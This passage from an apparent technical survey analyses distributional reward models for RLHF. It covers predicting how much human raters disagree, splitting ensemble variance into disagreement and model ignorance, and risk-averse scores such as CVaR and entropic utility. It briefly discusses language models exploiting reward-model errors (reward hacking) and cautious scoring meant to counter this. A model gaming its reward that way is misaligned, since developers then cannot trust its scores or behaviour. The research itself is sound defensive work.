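The comparison also doesn't separate predicting an answer's mean from predicting its spread. A model that predicts each answer's mean well but gives every answer the same spread would also beat the global prior on Wasserstein distance. Wang and colleagues didn't include such a baseline. They did test predicting a single value for each answer, which had the worst L1 distances (about 1.4), but that only shows that some spread is better than none.

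Their second test bears more directly on disagreement. They placed each answer's samples on the 0-to-4 scale and counted the output as multimodal if the samples fell into separate regions. For helpfulness, the output was multimodal for 37.6 percent of answers whose human ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5 percent of those whose ratings differed by at least two points, and 63.2 percent of those with both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness were almost the same.

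Separate peaks become more common as people disagree more, but they are a weak sign that any single answer is polarized. In 1,000 answers with HelpSteer2's mix of ratings, about 454 would have separate peaks. Of those, 154 (34 percent) would be polarized, with both low and high human ratings, compared with 24 percent of all answers. Raters would nearly agree on another 212. Using separate peaks to distinguish polarized answers from those with near agreement gives an AUROC of about 0.63, similar to the rating classifier's result on pairs.

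### Asking a language model how much people disagree

Developers could also ask a language model what share of people would prefer each answer, which requires no special reward model or training on repeated human judgments. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* tested this method on HelpSteer2 preferences, posts that raters had judged for hate speech, and three questions about the emotions in online comments. The language models had 8 to 671 billion parameters. Some were chat models trained with RLHF, which answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Others were reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, trained on problems with checkable answers. All of them are old by late-2026 standards, so the exact numbers may not hold for current models.

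The researchers measured success in two ways. The first is the correlation between the predicted and actual variance of raters' votes over 1,000 random items, where the variance is $p(1-p)$ if a share $p$ of raters choose a label. This measures how well the model identifies the items that divide people. The second is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, which they also calculated for 200 divided items, where at least two raters opposed the majority and the minority made up between a third and a half of the raters.

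Asking for the share directly gave a higher correlation in 95 percent of the comparisons than asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. This makes sense because a model that predicts a 60-to-40 split should give the majority's label all ten times, which looks like complete agreement.

The table shows the results for HelpSteer2, averaged over the five model sizes. The last two rows show results for small text models that the researchers trained on the vote shares of 1,250 pairs.

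| Method | Correlation with actual variance | Gap, random pairs | Gap, divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, direct answer | 0.143 | 0.254 | 0.272 |
| Chat models, reasoning first | 0.177 | 0.250 | 0.202 |
| Reasoning models | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| ModernBERT, trained | 0.003 | 0.269 | 0.094 |
| DeBERTa, trained | 0.020 | 0.272 | 0.109 |

Across all five datasets, having the chat models write out their reasoning improved the correlation in 64 percent of comparisons and the gap on divided items in 70 percent. The reasoning models beat the chat models on divided items in only 18 percent of comparisons, and making them think longer rarely helped. The results on random items were mixed.

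The researchers read 40 cases in which a large reasoning model and a large chat model disagreed sharply. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning model's output focused on the written guidelines and treated them as rules everyone would apply the same way, while the chat model's output covered how people from different backgrounds might react. For example, the reasoning model didn't classify "the left" as a protected group in a post mocking it, but the chat model's output included the argument that people on the left might find the post offensive.

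A model can do well on divided items by always predicting an even split. If the minority share is always between a third and a half, a model that predicts 50 percent every time has an average gap of at most 0.17, which is better than the best language model's 0.18 on HelpSteer2. This is probably why the small trained models did well, since they could identify almost none of the pairs people disagreed about. The reasoning models' poor results therefore show that they predict lopsided votes too often, but not that they are worse at recognizing which items divide people.

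The best correlation on HelpSteer2 was 0.23, so the predictions explain only about 5 percent of the variation in disagreement. Predictions were much better on hate speech, where the best language model reached 0.46 and DeBERTa, trained on 2,000 posts, reached 0.55. Giving the language models five examples with their human vote shares usually improved predictions on hate speech but worsened them on HelpSteer2. None of these methods seems to predict well from the text whether people will disagree about a chatbot's answer.

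A language model's confidence in its own answer can't replace an estimate of how much raters disagree. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer one answer, and a model picks it with 100 percent confidence. If the majority's choice counts as correct, that confidence is fully justified, but it doesn't show that 40 percent of the raters disagreed.

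## Does the spread show human disagreement or the model's own ignorance?

The spread usually reflects both, and a single predicted distribution doesn't show how much comes from each. Suppose a reward model predicts equally wide distributions for two answers. One tells students about the Pell Grant, information that some of them need and others find tedious. The other explains a point of Estonian tax law, which the training data barely covers. Experts would agree on whether the tax answer is right, so training on ratings of similar answers would narrow its distribution. Until then, developers should be careful with its score. More ratings of the grant answer would only confirm that students differ, and developers would still have to decide whose judgment counts.

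Developers who mistake human disagreement for the model's ignorance waste labels trying to narrow the spread. The opposite mistake may lead them to treat the model's error as the opinion of a minority.

### What three reward models call uncertainty

Siththaranjan and colleagues wanted their distributions to capture disagreement, not the effects of limited data. Other researchers train models to produce a very similar output, but use it to judge how reliable a score is.

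*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduced URM, the mean-and-variance model from the earlier benchmark comparison. URM predicts a normal distribution for each of several rated attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. The paper treats the predicted variance as variation in human judgments and uses differences between several trained copies of the model to detect gaps in the model's knowledge.

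Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, learn their normal distributions from comparisons. They measure uncertainty by how much the distributions of different answers overlap, and lower the reward when the overlap is large. But two narrow distributions with the same mean also overlap completely, so a large overlap can mean that everyone finds the answers equally good. *RewardUQ* classifies both models, along with the one by Siththaranjan and colleagues, as measuring aleatoric uncertainty.

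In *PRISM* (unrelated to the PRISM dataset mentioned earlier), Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty inside one model. Their main model adds eight small sets of outputs, called experts, to a frozen 3-billion-parameter language model. Each expert predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every answer, and a router weights the experts according to the prompt. Differences between the experts' means are meant to represent different tastes, such as a liking for humour or for rigour, while the variance within each expert is meant to represent epistemic uncertainty.

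The training formula gives that variance a different meaning. Each expert predicts the chance that a rater prefers A to B as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\left(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2\right)}}$$

Suppose an expert's means for A and B are 2 apart. With almost no spread, the expert predicts that 88 percent of raters will prefer A. If only 65 percent do, and other comparisons hold the means fixed, the best fit gives each answer a standard deviation of about 3.5. A million more comparisons with the same 65 percent split would leave the standard deviation at 3.5, so the spread can't be ignorance due to limited data.

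Zhou and colleagues prove that a label contradicting an expert's ranking increases that expert's variance, which they describe as "admitting ignorance". But a rater with a different opinion also produces such labels. Some conflicts appear as differences between experts. On a synthetic dataset in which the preferred answer depends on the criterion, the experts formed two groups with opposite rankings. Any conflict that eight experts can't represent still increases the variance.

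Their main evidence that the variance reflects ignorance is that it was 25 percent higher on the benchmark RewardBench, which they count as unfamiliar, than on HelpSteer2, which was in the training data. However, the two sets contain different kinds of prompts, and people may disagree more about one of them. RewardBench also isn't entirely unfamiliar, because it has a safety section and the training data included two datasets about harmful requests.

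The variance seems to carry useful information. Language models trained with a reward that included it scored 0.4 to 1.0 points higher on the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark than models trained on the experts' weighted means alone. That result doesn't show what kind of uncertainty helped. The published reward formula also squares the difference between an answer's means and those of a baseline answer, so it would reward an answer for being much worse than the baseline. The code presumably differs from the formula.

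### Splitting the variance of an ensemble

The standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task from different random starting points or different samples of the data. If each member is a distributional reward model, the total variance splits into two parts.

Suppose there are $M$ models, and model $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for an answer. Pick a model at random and draw a score $r$ from its distribution. For any one model, the average of $r^2$ is $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. Averaging over the models and subtracting the square of the overall mean, $\bar\mu$, gives

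$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\right) - \bar\mu^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

The total variance is therefore the average predicted variance plus the variance of the predicted means. The first term is large when the models predict that people's judgments vary widely, and the second is large when the models predict different mean scores for the same answer.

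The table shows what four models might predict for the grant and tax answers.

| Answer | Predicted means | Average predicted variance | Variance of the means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant | 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Tax law | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Both answers have an overall mean of 1.0 and nearly the same total variance, so a cautious score based on the total would be almost the same for both. Splitting the variance shows that the models make similar predictions for the grant answer, and that each predicts people will disagree about it. For the tax answer, every model predicts that people will nearly agree, but two predict scores near 0 and two predict scores near 2.

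A single distributional model gives only a predicted variance, and an ensemble of ordinary reward models gives only the variance of their means, so neither can fully separate human disagreement from the model's own ignorance.

### Where the split fails

The variance of the means reveals only errors that differ between models. Models that share a starting point and training data also share errors. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and a part of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Ten such models would have a variance of about 0.09 between their means, while the average squared error of their combined prediction would be about 1.01. If the training data never mention Estonian tax law, all the models might give an answer about it the same wrong score because of its confident tone.

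The variance of the means can also be too large. Comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant, so two models can rank every answer identically and still give very different scores. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps each model's scores centred near zero.

The predicted variance is also an estimate. On an unfamiliar prompt, a network still outputs some variance, and nothing in its training ensures that the number is right. Suppose four models all predict a mean of 1.0 for an answer, but two predict a variance of 0.04 and two predict 1.96. The formula gives 1.00 + 0.00, so all of the spread appears to come from disagreement among people. But two of the models predict almost no disagreement and two predict a lot, and the formula has no term for differences between the predicted variances.

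Ignorance can even produce a large predicted variance that all the models in an ensemble share. A reward model that can't distinguish correct solutions to a maths problem from wrong ones will predict very mixed ratings for each solution, even if raters agree about every one. Every member would learn the same wide distribution, so the split would count all the variance as human disagreement.

### Doubtful verdicts in mathematics

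Wang and colleagues' diffusion reward models show that one spread can respond to both human disagreement and the model's own ignorance. The models' samples formed separate peaks more often when raters disagreed about an answer. They also helped detect mistakes on tasks with objectively correct answers, where people's values aren't at issue.

On these tasks, the reward model picked the best of several candidate answers. The table shows the effect of setting aside the 30 percent of cases in which the runner-up's sampled scores most often beat the winner's.

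| Task | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on the clearest 70% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 44.7 | 48.3 | 3.6 |
| Mathematics | 50.8 | 57.0 | 6.2 |
| Questions from many academic subjects | 60.9 | 62.9 | 1.9 |
| Following checkable instructions | 62.9 | 64.3 | 1.4 |
| Programming | 69.4 | 70.4 | 1.0 |

The average gain was 2.8 percentage points, but it would have been about 25 if every rejected case had been a mistake, so the signal is real but weak.

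The benefit of setting aside uncertain cases may not come from the width of the distributions. The runner-up often beats the winner when the distributions are wide, but also when their means are close. An ordinary reward model could also set aside cases with small score gaps, and the reported results don't compare the two methods. Some of the spread may also be disagreement that the model learned from its training data, since raters differ over a mathematical answer when only some of them notice a mistake. Even so, a wide distribution for a proof doesn't mean that its correctness is a matter of taste.

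### How much retraining changes a score

An ensemble of ordinary reward models avoids some of this confusion, because its members learn from the same judgments and differ only because of variation in training. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) measured how much such models differ. They trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma-2B-it on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze everything except the last layer, added nine copies of that layer, and trained all ten on the same data.

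On the four sections of RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred answer ranged from about 3 to 14, with an average above 4. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, and in a Bradley-Terry model, increasing the score gap between two answers from 0 to 2 raises the predicted preference for the higher-scoring one from 50 to 88 percent. The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied considerably from copy to copy, so the copies' scores differed by more than an added constant.

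These differences aren't human disagreement, and they don't measure the model's ignorance very well. All ten copies relied on the same frozen network, so they shared any mistake in how it represents the text. The nine new layers also started from random weights and trained for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate. Some of the variation may therefore be left over from the random start, and longer training might have removed it without any new data.

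Banerjee and colleagues designed a penalty for uncertain rewards and applied it to simulated disagreement. They prompted language models to represent a diverse population and give a range of likely scores between 1 and 100 for how pleasing a text is. They took the midpoint of the range as the true reward and calculated the variance as if every score in the range were equally likely. But if half the readers love a poem and half hate it, there is no true score that more data could reveal.

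*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately, then combines them into one discount on the reward. The discount is based on the assumption that a reward is more likely to be wrong when the models disagree or when the human scores differ. This makes sense if the scores differ because some raters missed an error, but the discount would also lower the reward for the grant answer, where the scores differ because students have different needs.

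### An uncertainty that ignores how people voted

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of measuring epistemic uncertainty. The first trains several small networks on top of a frozen language model. The second trains several sets of adjustments throughout the language model's layers. The third switches off random parts of one model's final representation and records how much the scores change. The fourth, a Bayesian linear model, calculates how precisely the training data determine the weights of a single last layer.

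The researchers trained all four methods on three preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench. Each method gave every answer a score and an interval around it, and a verdict counted as confident if the two answers' intervals didn't overlap. For example, if A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.5, and each score could be off by 0.3, the intervals overlap between 0.7 and 0.8, so the verdict doesn't count as confident. The predicted share of raters who prefer A could be anywhere from 48 to 75 percent.

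The study ranked the methods by a score that rises with confident correct verdicts and falls with confident mistakes. The Bayesian linear model did best in most settings but was worse than the small networks on one of the three datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods with a frozen language model did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model on 26 million comparisons. The improvements shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

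The Bayesian linear model shows what a pure measure of epistemic uncertainty looks like. If $z$ is the list of numbers that describes an answer, its uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top$$

Here $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ describe the winner and the loser of training comparison $i$, $\lambda$ is a constant and $I$ is the identity matrix. Swapping the winner and the loser leaves $H$ unchanged, so the uncertainty depends on which answers people compared but not on which they preferred. Suppose a single number describes each answer, the two answers in every comparison differ by 1, and $\lambda = 1$. An answer with $z = 1$ then has an uncertainty of 0.1 after 99 comparisons and 0.05 after 399, whether the raters were unanimous or evenly split. The variance in PRISM, by contrast, depends on how people voted and need not shrink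 with more comparisons.

On contested data, the ranking score in *RewardUQ* would penalize even a model that predicts the split among raters exactly. Suppose a model has been trained on enough comparisons to estimate precisely how far A leads B, and that lead corresponds to 51 percent of raters preferring A. Its intervals are tiny and don't overlap, so its ranking of A above B counts as confident. If the test label comes from one random rater, that ranking will count as a confident mistake 49 percent of the time. RewardBench mostly contains pairs with a clear winner, so this probably had little effect on the published results.

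### Ambiguity without people

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses both kinds of uncertainty to reduce the number of outside labels it needs. It trains a language model and an ensemble of reward models at the same time. For each prompt, the language model writes 20 answers and each reward model votes for the answer it scores highest. *AERO* uses the entropy of the votes to measure how divided they are. Entropy is zero when the vote is unanimous and highest when the votes are spread evenly. Prompts with divided votes go to an outside judge for a label, and the ensemble labels the rest.

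A second step removes pairs that look inherently ambiguous. It calculates the entropy of each reward model's predicted preference, which is highest (0.69) at an even split, and discards pairs whose average entropy across the models is above 0.6. If the reward models agree with one another, this removes every pair with a predicted preference between 29 and 71 percent. That would include the running example, where 69 percent of raters prefer A.

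AERO needed far fewer labels than the strongest earlier method. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, it used 31,500 labels, and the trained model won 15.3 percent of comparisons on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length. The earlier method used 45,300 labels and reached 14.2 percent. With the larger Llama-3-8B, both methods reached 44.4 percent, but AERO used 18,300 labels and the earlier method used 27,300. When Singhal and colleagues instead chose the same proportion of prompts for the judge at random, results were worse in all three runs. Disagreement between reward models therefore helps identify which prompts are worth labeling.

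Removing the ambiguity filter made little difference, which isn't surprising because the labels came from another reward model. This judge always labels the same pair the same way, so the experiment contained no human disagreement. The filter still discarded pairs as ambiguous when the predicted gap between their two scores was small, even though the judge had a fixed preference in each pair. With human raters, the same filter would discard many of the contested pairs, and much of the evidence that a minority objects would be lost with them.

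The vote entropy isn't a pure measure of ignorance either. If two of the 20 answers are almost identical and clearly the best, tiny differences in score can split the vote between them. The prompt then goes to the judge, even though choosing between them hardly matters.

### Checks against measured disagreement

Researchers have tested the split more directly in other fields, where several people labelled each item. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained five networks to recognize emotions in photographs of faces, each labelled by ten people. They split the uncertainty with entropies instead of variances. The part meant to show disagreement correlated with actual disagreement among the labellers at 0.66, but the part meant to show ignorance also did, at 0.59. Both parts rose when the researchers blurred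 or otherwise damaged the images, and they detected the damage almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.587 and 0.599. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, instead used the labellers' own answers to train a separate output to predict disagreement. On restaurant reviews, where they measured ambiguity by how often labellers chose "unknown", this output's correlation with human ambiguity was 0.74, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble. On a dataset with 28 emotions, the correlations were only 0.18 and 0.11. Training on measured disagreement thus seems to work better than inferring it from the split, though some disagreement remains hard to predict from the text.

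### Tests that would separate the two

Repeated ratings are the most direct test. Developers could take 200 new answers for which a model predicts a variance of about 1.0 and have two people rate each one. Averaging half the squared difference between the two ratings would give the true variance to within about 10 percent if opinions are roughly normal. A result near 1.0 would support the view that the predicted variance reflects disagreement. A result of 0.3 would mean that most of it came from something else, such as the model's inability to tell some answers apart. The test requires the predictions and the ratings to be on the same scale. For a model trained only on comparisons, developers could still check whether answers with wider predicted distributions get more varied ratings.

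Another test is to enlarge the training set and see which part of the variance shrinks. If the variance of the means falls in proportion to the amount of data, four times as many examples would reduce the total for the tax answer from 1.09 to 0.34, while the total for the grant answer would stay at about 1.00. The new examples have to cover similar subjects, because more poems won't teach a model tax law. Any variance that remains isn't necessarily disagreement, though. A frozen language model may not represent whatever distinguishes a correct solution from a wrong one, and more ratings can't fix that. So developers would also need repeated ratings of the same answers.

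Unfamiliar prompts provide a third test, if the comparison is fair. The table shows how the two parts of the variance should behave if the split works.

| Test answers | Average predicted variance | Variance of the means |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject, raters agree | Low | Low |
| Familiar subject, raters disagree | High | Low |
| Unfamiliar subject, raters agree | Low | High |
| Unfamiliar subject, raters disagree | High | High |

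Comparing two benchmarks, as Zhou and colleagues did, changes both the subject and how much people disagree. Developers could avoid this by training two ensembles on equally large datasets, one with questions about tax law and one without, and testing both on the same tax answers. Human disagreement about those answers is the same for both ensembles, so it can't explain a difference in predicted spread. If leaving out tax law widened the predicted distributions for answers that experts agree on, the predicted variance would also reflect the model's ignorance.

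## How is a distribution turned into a cautious score?

To choose between answers or train on them, developers need to summarize each answer's predicted distribution as a single number. If they use the mean, one rater's very high rating can offset another's very low one. A risk-averse score gives extra weight to low ratings. Researchers use several risk-averse scores, which can rank the same two answers differently.

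### Four formulas

The table shows each formula applied to the running example, where A has a normal distribution with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 1.0, and B has a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2.

| Score | Formula | A | B | B scores higher if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mu$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | Never |
| 0.01-quantile | $\mu - 2.33\sigma$ | −1.33 | 0.03 | The quantile is below 0.27 |
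| Average of the worst 1% | $\mu - 2.67\sigma$ | −1.67 | −0.03 | The share is below 61% |
| Mean minus $k$ standard deviations, $k=1$ | $\mu - k\sigma$ | 0.00 | 0.30 | $k$ is above 0.625 |
| Entropic score, $\beta = 1$ | $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ | 0.50 | 0.48 | $\beta$ is below 0.96 |

The $\alpha$-quantile of a normal distribution is $\mu + z_\alpha\sigma$, where $z_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. A and B tie when $1.0 + z_\alpha = 0.5 + 0.2z_\alpha$, which gives $z_\alpha = -0.625$ and $\alpha \approx 0.27$.

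A quantile stays the same however bad the scores below it are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages those scores. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, write it as the average of all the quantiles $q_u$ up to $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u\, du$$

CVaR is more cautious than the quantile at the same $\alpha$, and so B overtakes A much sooner.

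Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean is equivalent to using a quantile if every distribution is normal. For other shapes, it penalizes unusually good judgments as much as unusually bad ones. For example, it gives the same score to the two earlier answers that both had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.1, even though a fifth of the raters gave one a 0 and a fifth gave the other a 4.

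The entropic score has the general form

$$S = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

where $r$ is a score drawn from the answer's distribution. Low scores dominate the average because $e^{-r/\beta}$ grows quickly as $r$ falls, and a smaller $\beta$ makes them dominate more. With $\beta = 1$, the two skewed answers get 1.29 and 1.58, with the lower score for the one that some raters gave a 0. The divisive answer, with half 0s and half 4s, gets 0.68, while the dull answer that everyone rates 2 keeps its 2.

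Dorka uses a different-looking formula, the exponential utility

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[-e^{-\lambda r}\right]$$

If $\lambda = 1/\beta$, then $S = -\beta\log(-U)$. $S$ rises whenever $U$ rises, so the two formulas always rank answers the same way. With $\lambda = 1$, the utility is −0.607 for A and −0.619 for B, which matches A's narrow lead in $S$ of 0.50 to 0.48.

### An opponent who can worsen the scores

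Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the entropic score from an imaginary contest. The reward model predicts a distribution $p$ for an answer. An opponent may replace it with any other distribution $Q$, but pays for the change in proportion to the KL divergence between them. The answer's score is what remains after the opponent has done its worst:

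$$S = \min_Q \left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\}$$

The opponent does best by multiplying the probability of each score $r$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescaling, which moves probability toward low scores. Substituting that choice into the formula gives the entropic score.

For a normal distribution, the opponent lowers the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves the width unchanged. The divergence is then $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, which gives a penalty of $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, half the reduction in the mean. With $\beta = 1$, the opponent lowers A's mean from 1.0 to 0, and adding the penalty of 0.5 gives a score of 0.50. B's distribution is so narrow that moving it far would incur a very large penalty, so the opponent lowers its mean only from 0.50 to 0.46. Adding the penalty of 0.02 gives a score of 0.48.

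Hahami and colleagues use this result to connect three common ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models. Each model's score starts out equally likely. If $\beta$ is very large, the opponent leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the result is the ensemble's mean. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the opponent puts all the probability on the lowest score, so the result is the worst case. For values of $\beta$ in between, if the scores are roughly normal, the result is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table shows this for the four models from earlier that scored the tax answer 0, 0, 2 and 2.

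| $\beta$ | Entropic score | Mean minus variance$/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | −4.00 |

The variance penalty works well when $\beta$ is large, but when $\beta$ is small it produces a score far below all four models' predictions. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure with ten models, eight of which give an answer a high score and two a low score.

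The score is cautious because its derivation assumes an opponent, so the derivation doesn't show that uncertainty calls for caution. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic score by treating $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer is good and averaging over the possible rewards. For a normal distribution this gives $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so with $\beta = 1$, A would get 1.50 and B would get 0.52. They choose the pessimistic version to stop a language model from exploiting the reward model's errors.

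### Whose uncertainty?

Hahami and colleagues are concerned with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the reward model has learned. They state that the variance term helps only if it tracks this uncertainty. The opponent makes sense in that setting because the true score may well be worse than the estimate, and optimization tends to find the answers that the reward model overestimates.

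If the distribution shows disagreement among people, the same formula needs another justification. The opponent would have to replace satisfied raters with dissatisfied ones. For the divisive answer with $\beta = 1$, it would raise the share who give a 0 from 50 to 98 percent. A developer who doesn't know who the users will be may want protection against such a shift. But the formula allows a different set of hostile raters for each answer. It can score an essay for a policy as if the raters opposed the policy and an essay against it as if they supported it, but no real population could do both.

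Caution about an estimated average differs from the other kinds because it fades as ratings accumulate. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate answers when raters disagree, starts from a lower confidence bound on each answer's mean. The main part of the margin is proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ ratings, so it takes many more ratings to estimate a contested answer's mean precisely. Suppose the bound is $\mu - 2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With four ratings, A gets 0 and B gets 0.30. With 100 ratings, A gets 0.80 and B gets 0.46, which puts A ahead. A's 0.01-quantile is −1.33 however many people rate it. *DARC* therefore describes its bound as statistical conservatism and not as equivalent to CVaR.

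### Too much caution

A score built on the worst case can discard useful information. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study an opponent who may change the scores of all the answers to a prompt by a fixed total amount. Suppose two answers have single scores of 1.0 and 0.5, and the opponent may change the scores by 1 in total. A language model trained to maximize the worst-case value would give each answer half the time. The opponent lowers the score of whichever answer is more frequent, so the safest choice is an even split, which ignores the fact that one answer scored higher.

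Wang and colleagues instead minimize the worst-case regret. Regret is the gap in value between the language model and the best model for the altered scores. In the same example, this gives the better answer 75 percent of the time.

They tested both ideas by training a language model with half a billion parameters and grading it with a reward model that wasn't used in the training. The largest improvement was 0.79 for worst-case value, 1.27 for ordinary training with the same algorithm and no protection, and 1.43 for worst-case regret. An ensemble with a variance penalty reached 1.00, also below ordinary training, but the same kind of ensemble without the penalty reached only 0.94, so the penalty probably wasn't the cause. Because the experiment dealt with errors in single scores and used another reward model as the judge, it doesn't show how well caution about human disagreement would work.

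### Choosing an answer or training a model

Developers can use a cautious score in two places. One is best-of-N, where they draw $N$ answers from a finished language model and keep the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters here, so the exponential utility and the entropic score, which rank answers the same way, always pick the same answer.

Best-of-N selection shows why errors call for caution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which compares ordinary and pessimistic selection, proves that if the true quality of the answers is normally distributed, no rule for selecting one of $N$ answers can average more than $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. For 100 answers, this limit is 3.0, and the best answer is actually 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. The same arithmetic applies to a reward model's errors. If 100 answers are equally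 good and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score will be about 2.5 too high. If half the answers have errors five times as large as the rest, the winner will nearly always come from that half. Subtracting a multiple of the spread counteracts this, provided that the spread measures the size of the errors. It doesn't help if the means are accurate and the spread only reflects disagreement between people.

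In policy training, the cautious score $S$ replaces the reward $r(x,y)$ in the objective. The sizes of the gaps between scores matter, as well as their order, because training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{S/\beta}$. Here $\beta$ is the penalty weight in the training objective. The opponent has its own $\beta$, which Hahami and colleagues set equal to this one for simplicity, though they say the two need not be equal.

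The opponent's $\beta$ has a large effect on the result. In the earlier example with only A and B to choose from and a penalty weight of 0.1, a language model trained on the means gives A more than 99 percent of the time. With an opponent's $\beta$ of 1, the scores are 0.50 and 0.48, and a model trained on them gives A 55 percent of the time. If the opponent's $\beta$ is also 0.1, the scores are −4.0 and 0.3, and the model almost never gives A. If the opponent's $\beta$ is tied to the penalty weight, a developer who lowers the weight to let the language model drift further also makes the reward far more cautious.

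The exponential utility and the entropic score also have different effects in training. Suppose a language model gives an answer everyone scores −1 half the time and an answer everyone scores 1 the other half. Its average entropic score is 0, the same as for a model whose answers everyone scores 0. With $\lambda = 1$, its average utility is −1.54, compared with −1 for the other model. Dorka used the utility as the reward, which discourages variation between answers as well as disagreement about each one.

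### Doubling the scale

Comparisons alone don't determine the scale, so a model could just as well double every mean and standard deviation. The 0.01-quantiles would become −2.65 for A and 0.07 for B, and B would still be ahead. Rankings by CVaR or by the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation wouldn't change either, because every term doubles.

The entropic score does not, because doubling the standard deviation quadruples the variance. With $\beta = 1$, the scores before doubling are

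$$1.0 - \frac{1.0}{2} = 0.50 \quad \text{for A}, \qquad 0.5 - \frac{0.04}{2} = 0.48 \quad \text{for B}$$

and afterwards they are

$$2.0 - \frac{4.0}{2} = 0 \quad \text{for A}, \qquad 1.0 - \frac{0.16}{2} = 0.92 \quad \text{for B}$$

The preferred answer changes even though the model makes the same predictions about people. Doubling $\beta$ as well would restore the order, so a value of $\beta$ is meaningful only once something else fixes the scale. Ratings fix the scale; for example, Dorka converted every attribute to a range from 0 to 1 before training.

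Lower quantiles avoid the problem in best-of-N, but only partly in policy training. B's lead at the 0.01-quantile doubles from 1.36 to 2.72. With a penalty weight of 1, that raises B's share of the answers from 80 to 94 percent.

### Estimating the far tail

The lower the quantile, the more it depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Suppose 97 percent of raters give an answer a 4 and 3 percent give it a 0. The 0.01-quantile is 0, but a normal distribution with the same mean (3.88) and standard deviation (0.68) would put it at 2.3. A model that predicts only a mean and variance could therefore get both right and still underestimate how much the minority dislikes the answer.

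A quantile model misses that minority completely if its lowest quantile level is above the minority's share. Dorka applies the utility to each of the 19 predicted quantiles, the lowest of which is the 0.05-quantile, and averages the results. For this answer, all 19 quantiles equal 4, so the entropic score calculated from them is also 4, while the true score is 3.04 with $\beta = 1$. The gap is smaller for smooth distributions, but it doesn't vanish. Even if the model predicted all 19 quantiles of answer A exactly, A's entropic score would be 0.64 instead of 0.50.

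A categorical model can represent the 3 percent, but its quantiles can only take the values on its list. If the predicted share of 0s rises from 0.9 to 1.1 percent and the rest are 4s, the 0.01-quantile falls from 4 to 0, while the average of the worst 1 percent (CVaR) falls only from 0.4 to 0. CVaR is therefore steadier with coarse categories, which matters because no one can expect a network to distinguish 0.9 percent from 1.1. Checking such a prediction for a single answer would also take about 300 ratings just to have a 95 percent chance of including even one member of a 1 percent minority.

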